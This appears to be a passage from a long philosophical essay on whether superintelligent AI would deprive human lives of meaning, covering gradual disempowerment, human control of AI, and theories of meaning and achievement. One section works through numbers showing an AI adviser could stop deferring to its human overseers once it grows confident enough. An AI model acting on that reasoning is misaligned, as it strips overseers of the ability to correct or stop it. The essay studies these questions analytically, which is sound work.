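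Enhancement would also not help people who declined it. A woman who refused an implant on religious grounds would still be outperformed at everything, and her enhanced brother would now outperform her too.

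## Would humans still decide what happens?

According to the control step, AI would end up deciding what happens because it does everything better than people. But people often keep the final say over others who know more than they do, and they can also lose it while still formally approving decisions. Suppose a city council has an AI adviser that drafts its plans for roads, housing and schools. The council still meets every month and votes in public, but it has accepted every plan for six years because the earlier ones worked.

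### Authority, control and understanding

The councillors have formal authority, which is the right to give orders, because a plan has no legal force until they vote for it. They have effective control if their orders change outcomes, for example if voting against a new tram line would stop it from being built. They have understanding if they know what they are choosing, including roughly what would happen if they chose something else.

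We can't tell from six years of unanimous votes whether the council has effective control, because the adviser may simply have learned what the councillors want. It depends on what would happen if they voted no. If the adviser then drew up the plan they preferred and the city carried it out, they would be in control even if they never used their veto. But suppose the city dismissed its own engineers years ago, and its lenders would call in their loans as soon as it departed from the adviser's plans. The councillors would probably have to reverse a no vote within weeks, so their formal authority would give them very little control.

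A councillor can also control a decision without understanding it. If she picks one of two sealed envelopes, she determines which plan the city gets but doesn't know what the plan contains. A retired engineer who reads all 900 pages of the tram plan may understand it better than anyone on the council but have no say in it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements governing AI, along with every realistic means of regaining it. They could be disempowered in this sense and still hold formal authority. Depending on AI, or temporarily handing decisions to it, would not be enough. By this standard, the council is not permanently disempowered if it could train new engineers and take back the planning,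 even if that took ten years and the roads got worse in the meantime.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI setting out to take it. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they depend on human labour, taxes and consent, and this pressure works even when nobody consciously applies it. As AI replaces human work and thinking, institutions need people less, so the pressure weakens. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, but the paper argues that together they could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence.

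In the economy, people have influence as workers and as customers. Replacing human bus drivers with driverless buses, for example, removes the people who could refuse to keep to an unsafe timetable. If people no longer earn wages, they may also have less to spend, which gives firms less reason to make what people want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks even though they may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet their basic needs. The pet argument assumes a comfortable future, so it fits only relative disempowerment.

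A state funded by taxes needs its citizens to earn money. The paper compares a state that no longer needs this with today's rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue and have less need to answer to their citizens. If most of the city's money came from a data centre, the council would lose little when residents moved away. States have also needed people as soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom might refuse an order. The paper also expects politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, roughly as the eleven councillors do.

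Until now, a culture could last only if it kept people alive and productive, because a way of life that left people unable to feed themselves or raise children died out along with them. If AI could produce and pass on culture without people, that constraint would no longer apply. Residents might get their news from AI, discuss the tram line with AI, and come to think that only a crank would want councillors to interfere with the adviser. Changes in one area could then speed up changes in another, because money buys political and cultural influence, and culture affects what voters will allow.

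Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a blog post, welcomes the paper but calls all the known remedies "horrible, perhaps unthinkably so".

### Would people let it happen?

The obvious economic objection is that people would still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, accepts that wages would disappear but points out that income from capital would go to human owners. If AI systems earned wages, these might fall to subsistence level because it would be easy to make more AI systems, or governments could tax those wages at more than half. With so much money, people would also be the customers for culture and could refuse to pay for culture that harmed them. If their AI was well aligned, the few dozen people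 who run the leading countries and AI companies would have truthful superintelligent assistants to warn them that they were about to lose power, and it is hard to see why they would all ignore the warning.

The notes conclude that power is much more likely to end up with a few people than with none. They estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If that is right, the control step is false as stated, because some humans would still decide how things go. But a resident has no more say if the adviser's three owners control the city than if the adviser runs it by itself. For most people, the argument would still hold with human keepers in place of machines. The change might also be smaller than it sounds, since someone with one vote among 200,000 has little say now.

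Ownership may also protect people less than the objection assumes. Shares have value only while a state enforces the owner's rights, and the state is one of the institutions that might stop needing people. British kings once decided what to tax and spent the proceeds. Tax collectors still work in the King's name, but Charles III can do neither. An AI could serve the British state loyally without serving him. Similarly, an AI loyal to the council as an institution might not be loyal to the eleven people who sit on it.

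But English kings lost their powers through open conflict. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. Their example suggests that people with power notice when they are losing it and fight to keep it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of conflict. They include feedback that makes the danger worse, he writes, but none that would hold it back, such as organised opposition or people's tendency to resist when someone takes a freedom away. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very powerful AI could alone cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

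Jedlička is probably right that the process would not be smooth. Voters might throw out all eleven councillors and elect a slate that had promised to dismiss the adviser. But resistance works best while people still have something to withhold, and if everyone is comfortable, there may be little resistance until late in the process. Jedlička claims only that conflict could send events in directions the gradual scenarios leave out, not that it would end well.

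*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also constructs the most convincing version of the scenario it can, in which people choose not to hear the truth. In this version, there are about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular customers. Many customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant dangers. They adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, such as the belief that it is fine for AI to spend resources on things of no value to anyone. People who insist on the truth tend to build less AI, so they gradually lose influence. This answers the point about truthful assistants, since a truthful assistant can't warn people who have chosen to use a different one.

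Competition might force even a well-informed council to give up control. Suppose a city reviews each of its adviser's plans for three weeks, and businesses move to a neighbouring city that lets its adviser act at once. The slower city might have to drop its reviews to survive. But it could keep the right to set its goals and replace the adviser, which would barely slow it down. Competition therefore threatens people's control over how their goals are pursued much more than their control over the goals themselves, provided they can still tell whether the adviser is pursuing those goals.

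Some critics of the paper don't mind if people hand over the means. In the notes, they expect humans to do almost none of the decision-making. They think this is good if the AI is aligned, because they see people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and they compare leaving decisions to humans with "letting a 10 year old make big decisions". They defend the outcome, but they accept most of the argument's claim about control and its comparison with children.

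### What the ants couldn't ask for

A council can't give its adviser good instructions without some idea of what to ask for. Conitzer illustrates this problem with ants that try to align humans. In the case described earlier, humans who did only the tasks that ants understand failed to stop a disease. He then relaxes the restrictions in a series of imagined memoirs, each by a human whom the ants have aligned in a different way, and something goes wrong each time.

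In one memoir, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on huge farms, drop them beside the colonies and spear them. The ants could not have foreseen this, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. In another, the humans may do as they like as long as they don't change the ant hills, which the ants hold sacred. The humans fill Mars with laboratories and expand across the galaxy to protect the ants. The ants stay on Earth, although they might have liked to live on other planets if someone had altered their hills a little.

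Conitzer uses another memoir to show the limits of better explanation as a remedy. In it, humans may only inform the ants. The humans eventually tell them where to find food and where predators are, but can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the ants. Letting the humans act in ways that ants can recognise helps only slightly. They can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't use an antifungal, because no ant could understand what it was for.

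Humans might not be in the ants' position. A superintelligence might understand every subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime's study, or as several generations could working together. People could then follow its reasons with enough help and still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer considers this possibility but sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. He points out that people still find quantum physics very hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

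Quantum physics also suggests that explanation might go further for people than for ants, because people can judge what a technology does without understanding how it works. A councillor deciding whether to buy a hospital scanner needs to know what it does for patients, how often it is wrong and what it costs, and an adviser can tell her that without explaining the physics. Anyone might likewise be able to judge the results of many of a superintelligence's plans, even if nobody could follow the methods. Explanation would fail if people couldn't understand the results either, or if the results depended on so many other changes that any summary short enough to follow would leave out something the councillor cared about. She would also have to trust the adviser's account of the results, at least until they arrived.

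People can also ask for things they can't describe. The council could tell its adviser to do whatever would most help the residents, including things no councillor would have thought of. Ants can't make such a request, but if they could, it would have got them their antifungal. The adviser would then have to decide what counts as helping, though.

One way to limit that discretion is to have the AI work out what people would want if they understood what it understands. Yudkowsky calls a version of this idea "coherent extrapolated volition". Conitzer's last memoir describes humans who attempt this for ants through a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The council decides that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster, and engineers build the spaceships. Its members disagree about this, and they gave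 up asking the ants long ago. Conitzer doubts that it makes sense to ask what the ants would want, because an ant able to understand the offer would no longer be much like an ant. If the council settled for giving ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would mostly be following its own view of what is good for them.

An AI extrapolating what humans want would have more evidence than an owner has about a dog. A woman making decisions for her father, who has dementia, can go by what he used to say, what he chose when he was well and whom he trusted. People could also tell an AI how to interpret them, and correct it when it got them wrong. But when a choice is unlike anything her father ever faced, the daughter has to guess, and different guesses may fit everything he said equally well. Even if she guesses very well, she is still making the decision, with his wishes as evidence,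 much as an owner does after learning which park the dog likes.

So explanation can keep people in control of decisions whose results they can judge. For other decisions, extrapolation may serve people well, but it would not leave them in control.

### Who sets humanity's goals?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writing on the subject never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. This requires the ability to set and reset goals, a working cycle of observing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and subordinates whose goals are compatible with one's own. By this definition, people can stay in control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. They can also lose control without any AI gaining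 it, for example if fake evidence overwhelms the courts.

If the council decides to cut hospital waiting times and its adviser works out how, the council is in control of waiting times because it set a goal and achieved it, even if no councillor could have designed the plan. This changes if the adviser also draws up the list of goals and the councillors approve it without considering others. Chin and colleagues count several failures of goal-setting as loss of control, including being unable to agree on any goals, losing the ability to set them in one area of life, and being unable to change a goal already chosen. A council that could never drop its predecessors' target for waiting times would have lost some control, even if the hospitals ran well.

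Chin and colleagues include the phrase about foregone conclusions because nobody controls the sunrise, even though we all want the sun to rise and it reliably does. The phrase matters to the pet argument because a superintelligence might keep everyone healthy whatever anyone did or wanted. People might make health their goal and get it every time, but by this definition they would no more control it than they control the sunrise. A good outcome would still be under human control if the AI provided it because people asked, and would have done something else if they had asked for that.

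Whether humans have control also depends on which people we mean and what they are supposed to control. A family may be free to plan its own life in a country whose direction it can't affect. Humanity as a whole has had some power to set goals for itself, as when governments jointly set out to eradicate smallpox and succeeded. Chin and colleagues mention a view that humanity can't lose control because it never had any, and there is something to this, since nobody voted for the industrial revolution. Humanity's power has been patchy and slow, and most people have had only a tiny share in it, but it could still be lost.

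### Employers, experts and machines that defer

People might be able to direct AI that knows more than they do, as presidents direct better-informed generals. Similarly, someone who inherits an airline can close a route, and the pilots will stop flying it, even if she can't fly a plane or read a balance sheet.

The case that humans would still decide is stronger if designers can build AI to obey. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI systems to remain subservient however intelligent they become, because humans will set their goals (reported in Mohseni 2026, *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*). Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are. He argues that this machine will defer to people who try to control it.

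Suppose the council's adviser thinks a plan has a 60% chance of leaving the residents 10 points better off and a 40% chance of leaving them 10 points worse off (the numbers are invented). If the adviser acts without asking, the residents' expected gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it asks, and the councillors can recognise a bad plan and stop it, the expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6 points. So an adviser that cared only about the residents would ask.

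But suppose the adviser becomes 99% sure that its plan is good, and the councillors wrongly reject one good plan in ten. Acting alone is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 points. Asking is worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 10, or about 8.9, even if the councillors still catch every bad plan. An adviser that deferred only because it was unsure would have a reason to stop once it knew the residents well enough. Designers could instead make obedience a fixed rule, as LeCun's view suggests. People would then keep their veto, but they would sometimes reject the plans that would have helped them most.

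The widow also has advantages over her staff that people might not have over a superintelligence. Her pilots need their wages and licences. She can hire a second accountant to check the first, and she could learn to read the accounts herself with a few years' study. If the staff ignored her, a court would take her side.

Mohseni's model shows how much depends on this kind of leverage. People and AI divide a fixed stock of resources, which AI makes *s* times as productive in human hands, so people need a share of 1/*s* to be as well off as they were before AI. If *s* is 10, they need a tenth. Suppose a tenth is also enough to sustain the human work the AI relies on. An AI that didn't care about people would gain by giving them a tenth only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. Once it didn't need them at all, it would gain by giving them a tenth only if they could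 inflict a loss of more than a tenth on it if bargaining broke down. Mohseni assumes both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. People would then stay as well off as before only if the AI cared enough about them.

The model measures how well people do, not who makes the decisions. An AI might look after people generously but ignore their instructions, or it might obey them because its designers made it obedient. But the widow's instructions count largely because she has leverage, and without leverage people would depend on the AI's character. They might also have trouble keeping that character from changing. Mohseni finds that if versions of AI that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, aligned versions survive only as long as someone reliably penalises the others, by retiring them or taking business elsewhere.

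People could appoint loyal AI systems to watch other AI systems. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* includes an analogy about monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who sincerely speak up for them, but other humans in the city care only about their own growth and security. The representatives may protect the forest for a long time, but their success depends on how strong they are compared with the other humans. The monkeys can do little to affect that or even to follow what is happening.

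Biology offers few examples of very unequal partners that stay together as equals. Mohseni mentions mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. They have lasted inside their hosts, but most of their genes moved into the host's nucleus, giving the host control. His other example is domestication, which can benefit both species while giving one substantial influence over the other's reproduction and care.

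## Does a meaningful life depend on achievement?

If the capability and control steps both came true, people's efforts and choices would no longer affect how things turn out. According to the meaning step, their lives would then lack meaning, but that follows only if meaning depends on making a difference. Philosophers were debating whether it does long before people worried about AI.

Some philosophical theories imply that AI could take away little or none of life's meaning. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) describes supernaturalist theories, which trace meaning to God or a soul. Many supernaturalists grant that a life could have some small or passing meaning without anything spiritual, so on their view a superintelligence could take away only that smaller kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* also covers nihilism, the view that all our lives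 are already meaningless, which would leave no meaning for AI to take away. Most other theories locate meaning in how a person lives in the ordinary world. They differ over whether it depends on what she cares about, on what her activities are worth, or on both.

### Contented Sisyphus

In the Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down each time he reaches the top. Richard Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, changes the story so that the gods also put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. His work still achieves nothing, but he now has exactly the life he wants. Taylor thinks this gives his existence a meaning for him, though an irrational one.

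Taylor also imagines that the stones stay at the top of the hill and Sisyphus builds a beautiful temple out of them. His labour now has a point, but once he finishes he has an eternity to look at the temple, and Taylor thinks he would be infinitely bored. Taylor concludes that the builders of ancient civilisations found their meaning in the building, and that it doesn't matter that archaeologists now dig up only broken pots.

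This is a subjective theory, because it makes meaning depend on a person's own will. If a machine made better pots, a potter who loves throwing them would lose nothing, but one who wants to keep her village in plates would lose a great deal, because the village would no longer need hers. So on a subjective theory, whether the meaning step holds depends on what each person wants. The theory also allows a disturbing remedy, since a superintelligence could presumably change the disappointed potter's desires, as the gods changed Sisyphus's. Anyone who thinks she would then be worse off, however happy she was, has a reason to reject the theory. Taylor also argued, in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. That would rule out a contented stone-roller, who creates nothing, but not either potter, as long as they kept making pots of their own.

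Objective theories hold that some activities are worth more than others, whatever anyone feels about them. The best-known recent one comes from the philosopher Thaddeus Metz. In *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life*, Kershnar calls Metz's 2013 book the best single discussion of the subject. Metz argues, roughly, that lives like Darwin's, Mandela's and Dostoevsky's are meaningful because these people used their reason to engage with fundamental conditions of human existence, those that account for much else. Darwin explained why there are so many kinds of living thing, and Mandela helped to free a whole people to run their own lives. On this theory, loving to roll stones would not make Sisyphus's life meaningful.

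The implications of an objective theory for AI depend on whether it counts only results. If it does, a person's work adds no meaning to her life when the world would be just as good without it. Metz also counts the use of reason on something fundamental, which includes a student working through natural selection until she sees why it explains so much, even though Darwin discovered it first. But the people in Metz's examples all changed what others could know or do, and it is hard to think of a comparable life spent entirely on relearning what someone else had discovered. His theory seems to allow for meaning in life after superintelligence, though perhaps not as much as Darwin's life had.

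Susan Wolf's *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) combines the two approaches. Wolf holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. A man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand has a passion for something with no worth, while a conscripted soldier may do valuable work that he feels no connection to. Wolf also imagines that Sisyphus's stones, without his knowing it, scare off vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby town. If he doesn't care about the town, she thinks, his usefulness adds no meaning to his life. So on her theory, making a difference is not enough for meaning. This doesn't count against the meaning step, which requires only that making a difference be necessary.

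Wolf's own examples suggest that achievement isn't necessary either, at least not on a large scale. She writes about staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter, fussing over the angle of the wings. A machine could sew better wings in a minute, but her theory requires her to engage actively with something worth loving, not to make the best possible wings. She counts honouring a thing as engaging with it, along with creating, protecting and promoting it. A superintelligence might leave people little to protect or promote, but it could hardly honour things for them.

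Careers are harder to defend as a source of meaning. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lists the examples of "bankrupt" lives from Wolf's earlier essay "The Meanings of Lives". In one, a man builds up a company for his children, but new technology makes its product obsolete shortly before he retires. In another, a scientist's life's work becomes useless when someone else announces a breakthrough a few weeks before she would have reached the same result. Both of them loved what they did, and it was worth doing. If Wolf is right that such lives are bankrupt, the arrival of superintelligence could do the same to the lives of many people in mid-career at once.

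That seems harsh on the scientist, who spent decades thinking well about a real problem. Murphy (2021), in *Meaning and Mistakes in Philosophy and Life*, suggests that a life might be meaningful because someone attempted a difficult and worthwhile task and failed. *Giving Your Life Meaning*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, defends a stricter view. It holds that pursuing an aim gives a person's life purpose even if she fails, but her life gains meaning only insofar as she achieves the aims she freely devotes it to. On that view, AI's effect on the meaning of our lives depends on what counts as an achievement.

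### The achievement gap

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation opens an "achievement gap" at work, where valuable things still get made but fewer people can take credit for making them. They judge the size of an achievement by four things:

- the value of what the person produced;
- whether she played a significant part in causing it, beyond luck;
- what it cost her in effort, time and stress;
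- whether she did it voluntarily.

None of these settles the question on its own. Someone forced at gunpoint to finish a marathon would still have achieved something, even though he never wanted to run it.

If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker's achievements in it end. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in jobs that people share with machines. In a car factory, engineers who design a car that robots build keep much of the credit. Mechanics who maintain the robots contribute too, but Danaher and Nyholm compare them to a touring band's road crew, whose work matters less than the music. People have an even weaker claim to achievement if software designs the car and they assemble it as instructed. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm is already in this position, because he does none of the planning, however tiring the work may be.

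Automation can remove three of the four conditions for achievement. It leaves many workers with less valuable tasks, requires less effort from them, and breaks the link between their work and the product. It has much less effect on whether they work voluntarily, though some people never did. Even the people who build the machines may lose some credit. For example, the designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, did not work out its winning moves. Workers also cannot regain their achievements just by trying harder, because people are not praised for effort that serves no purpose.

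*Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, a published reply to Danaher and Nyholm, accepts that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the claim about achievement gaps is much less worrying because it rests on several ambiguities. Danaher and Nyholm suggest several remedies, including that people could take more pride in what their team achieves or look for achievement outside work, in sport, art and family projects.

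The second remedy depends on the fact that, in their argument, the factory machine removes the worker's achievement by taking her task away. If a woman bakes a loaf on Saturday morning, she is still the one who caused it, even if a machine could have baked it for her. She can lose the achievement only if the existence of a better baker makes her loaf worthless or her effort pointless.

Gwen Bradford, a philosopher who has written a book on achievement, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product, which need not have any value (*Featured Philosop-her*, 2016). Standing on top of Everest does nobody any good, yet climbing it was a great achievement for Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay. Someone who reached the same spot by helicopter would have achieved hardly anything. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying a pair of shoelaces can be an achievement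 for a man with one arm. The competence requirement rules out results that come from luck alone. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) explains this part of her view with the example of a man who wins the lottery. He caused his win by buying the ticket, and he beat enormous odds, but he used no skill to do it. A competent person may still benefit from luck, as happened with the development of penicillin.

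Bradford explains the value of difficulty through perfectionism, the theory that a good human life consists in exercising the capacities most characteristic of human beings. She counts both will and reason among these capacities. A difficult task exercises the will because it takes effort, and doing it competently exercises reason. According to a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she also thinks the combination is worth more than the same amounts of willpower and reasoning spent on separate activities. The reviewer gives the example of a student who could get all the knowledge in her doctoral dissertation from a pill, but would then miss out on having written it.

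On this account, a superintelligence removes very little. Everest would still be as steep, and people already bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. Bradford takes these hobbies as evidence that we value difficulty for its own sake, because we do things in our free time for no further reason. Bostrom's brain editing would work like the pill, but a student who wanted to write a dissertation could refuse it.

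Needless difficulty is a problem for Bradford's account. She admits that scrubbing all your clothes on a washboard would be an achievement, but says we shouldn't bother because we have more valuable achievements to pursue, such as a career or a family. That explanation would be weaker if machines had taken over most careers. The reviewer raises another problem with the example of a poet who writes superb short poems effortlessly, in bursts of inspiration. If achievements get their value from the will, her achievements have none of that value, which is hard to believe. The poems seem valuable for what they are, which suggests that the product matters more than Bradford allows.

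Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the value of an achievement's product doesn't fully explain the value of the achievement, but she agrees that a cure for cancer makes the work behind it more valuable. AI would take away this extra value. People would keep every achievement like climbing a mountain, but nobody could achieve something by meeting a need that would otherwise go unmet, because there would be no such needs. Danaher and Nyholm give more weight to the product, so they expect a bigger loss. They still credit Lee Sedol's championships to his skill, although they think it made no difference to the world who won.

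### What Lederman grieves for

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, has fits of dread about once a week at the thought that everyone may lose their job. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, a guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he tries to decide whether the dread is justified by asking what would be lost if machines did all the work and everything else went well.

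Lederman grew up thinking that one way for a life to go well was to figure something out, and only one person can be first to do that. Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, and Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to find Amundsen's flag there a month later. If machines make all the remaining discoveries, nobody will be able to live a life devoted to discovery. Lederman used to think this might be an irreparable loss, but an example about Alexander Fleming changed his mind. Suppose we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Fleming. We wouldn't think any less of Fleming's life, because he still relieved a vast amount of suffering and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem, and that being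 first doesn't matter.

He is right about being first, but the example is less reassuring than it seems. Fleming's discovery could still save lives because the alien's penicillin had never reached human patients. If a superintelligence had made penicillin, patients could already get it, so a human who rediscovered it could have the joy and the understanding but would not save anyone.

Lederman discusses that loss in terms of service, by which he means work that meets other people's significant needs and wants. He thinks service, unlike discovery, is good in itself, so the end of needed work would be a real loss, though not a loss overall. He writes that pessimists forget how bad most work is, and mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan whose 2021 post praising "lying flat" became a rallying point for overworked young people in China. The young Karl Marx thought that people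 fully realise their nature by producing what others need. Lederman suspects that he and Marx both mistook a value they were brought up with for a fundamental human one. He also thinks it is narcissistic to regret the end of other people's diseases because you can no longer be the one who cures them.

That last point is decisive against anyone who would keep the diseases, but it does less against the pet argument, whose defenders can welcome the cures and still say that the cured lack something. Lederman agrees that something is missing, but he thinks other goods would more than make up for it. People would still love their families and friends, and they could enjoy better art than any human has made and set themselves projects for the challenge. Understanding some truths, about our own existence or about mathematics, might be good for us no matter who found them first, and we would still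 have to weigh the arguments and make up our own minds. He also thinks no machine can take over the job of making yourself into the person you are, down to your sense of humour and your brand of patience. Even if a machine could design a more charming character for you, you wouldn't have made it yourself.

Lederman thinks such a world could be much better than ours, but he dreads it anyway. He compares his dread to grief for the dialects of Val Camonica, the valley in the Italian Alps where his wife's parents live. The dialects have separate words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and dried chestnuts that have been seasoned and boiled, but young people no longer speak them. He thinks it is reasonable to grieve for the dialects, though even the old people don't want to go back to when they couldn't be sure of a meal. His own grief is for a culture that taught him to be proud of producing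 knowledge. He told a reader he wanted to show that many people's hostility to the best case comes from personal grief, not from a well-founded belief that the world would be worse.

This explains why he might mourn and his grandchildren might not. It doesn't show that his grandchildren would have lost nothing, since people don't always miss a good thing they never had. Another reader, Jason Polak, objected that most people cannot find real meaning without objectives that go beyond games, and that only someone sheltered would think they could. Lederman answered that academics are often more narrowly attached to their jobs than other people are, but neither of them offered evidence.

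Lederman's explanation also leaves out the loss that he says is at the core of his dread. He describes his own research as a backwater of human thought, but he understands enough of what the leading figures are doing to feel part of a joint effort. Among superintelligences, he would no longer follow the work well enough to feel that. This loss has little to do with how his parents raised him, and his grandchildren would be no better placed to follow the work. Achievements of their own wouldn't help them either, because Lederman here values belonging to a larger project that he can understand, even when other people do the important parts.

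### When a machine could do it better

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much less worried. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he writes that it is very likely a mistake to believe a task is meaningless simply because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to get faster at biking up a mountain, and he doesn't care that someone somewhere is much faster. He also thinks meaning comes mostly from human relationships. People who want accomplishment could still spend years on a very difficult task, as they do now when they take on a research project or found a company.

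But founding a company differs from cycling. A cyclist wants to get himself up the mountain faster, and no machine can do that for him. A founder usually wants to make something that people need. In *Does meaning require authorship?*, a short reply to Amodei's essay, Gervet points out that a doctor wants to save lives and a teacher wants to shape the next generation. For many people, he writes, meaning comes from being a cause of the results, not just enjoying them. He asks whether humans can still be authors of history, rather than only its audience, once AI is better at nearly everything, and whether being the audience would be enough.

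Wanting to be the person who achieves something good, and not only to see it achieved, can be uncomfortable. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* describes two scientists, Andy and Beth, who both hope to cure cancer and are competing for the same funding. If Andy wanted only a cure, he would hope the money went to whichever of them was more likely to find one. According to the paper, wanting a meaningful life means wanting to be the one who succeeds. Most scientists probably want both, and today they can usually pursue both. A superintelligence would give Andy the cure but take away his chance to find it. It would be hard to sympathise with his complaint in front of a patient, but he would have lost something he had good reason to want.

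Three versions of one career show how far Amodei's reply applies. A biochemist spends nine years finding out how a parasite survives the standard drug. In the first version, which could happen today, a better biochemist in Kyoto would have done it in four years but was working on malaria instead. When the slower biochemist publishes her results, doctors change the treatment and patients recover. The existence of a better biochemist does not diminish what she achieved. Amodei is plainly right about this case, which best fits his remark that few people are the best at anything.

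Now suppose that an AI worked out the mechanism years ago and the answer is in a database, though she doesn't know it. Her work is just as difficult and skilful, and she understands the parasite just as well at the end, so Bradford would still call it an achievement. Whether her work helps anyone depends on who reads the database. If nobody would have looked, she is in Fleming's position and the patients owe their recovery to her. If hospitals check it every night, the patients have had the right drug all along, and she is like Wolf's scientist who was beaten by a few weeks. She would probably be distressed to learn this. That suggests she was never working only for the sake of the effort, and a theory on which all the value lies in her effort cannot easily explain her distress.

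In the last version, nobody has the answer yet, but she knows that an AI would work it out and explain it to her within a minute if she asked. She could still spend nine years on the problem, and the work would be just as hard. But helping patients could no longer be her reason, because asking the AI would help them nine years sooner. If people were ill and nobody else was going to ask, it would be wrong of her not to. She could have the AI tell the doctors and keep the answer from her while she worked it out herself. She would then be like someone who climbs a mountain on foot when she could take a helicopter, doing something hard because she wants to.

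Her skill and effort are the same in all three versions. In the second, if the hospitals check the database, she loses her contribution to other people but can still believe in it. In the third she loses the belief too, so she can't even aim to contribute by that route. Amodei's reply fits the first version, because a better scientist who is busy elsewhere leaves the work undone. But he expects AI to become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage no longer keeps people economically relevant, which would put a scientist much closer to the third version. She would have to give up a kind of meaning that depends on other people needing the result, and his example of the mountain doesn't replace it.

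How much she would lose depends on why she became a biochemist. If she had always been curious about parasites, she could go on studying them, with a better teacher than anyone has had. If she chose the subject at nineteen because her brother had died of an infection, the machine would have given her what she wanted most, and she would have to find another use for her training.

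## Could games, chosen projects and relationships give life enough purpose?

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argues that people who could have everything they wanted without effort would fill their lives with games, and he thinks this shows how valuable games are. He would have said, as praise, that a biochemist who spends nine years on a problem an AI could solve in a minute is playing a game. His hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who has played all summer and still defends his way of life to his disciples as he faces starvation.

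### Golf in utopia

Hurka (2019), in *From golf to Grand Theft Auto, why do we love playing games?*, divides Suits's definition of a game into three parts. First, a game has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, which in golf is getting a ball into a hole in the ground. Second, its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer can't carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. Third, the players accept the rules because they want to reach the goal in the way the rules allow, so a golfer doesn't wish she could use her hands. Suits summarizes playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

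Suits's definition of a game covers mountaineering, since a climber would refuse a helicopter ride, but not Ring-a-ring o' Roses, which he considers a kind of dance. It also excludes a postman who does his round on foot because his van has broken down, since he would get rid of the obstacle if he could.

Getting a ball into a hole is worth nothing in itself, so Hurka concludes that, apart from the fun, golf's value must lie in succeeding at something difficult, which is a pure form of achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, Hurka and the philosopher John Tasioulas disagree about what playing a game is, but both think that play and achievement can be good for their own sake.

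In Suits's Utopia, people can get a beautiful house, an ideal sex partner or a complete scientific understanding of the universe by snapping their fingers. He thinks they would eventually go back to bricklaying, carpentry and science because these take skill. Their old work would become a game, because its obstacles would now be unnecessary.

Suits makes the stronger claim that games would be the only worthwhile activity left. To support this claim, he has to argue that art, love and friendship would disappear along with scarcity, as Erspamer and Ridge (2021) explain in *Are there really games in Utopia?*. That is hard to believe of friendship, since people don't like their friends only because friends are scarce. *Suits' Utopia and Human Sports* (2019) describes the view that people in Utopia would inevitably play games as obviously false but the view that they could as defensible, and a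 reply to the pet argument needs only the weaker view.

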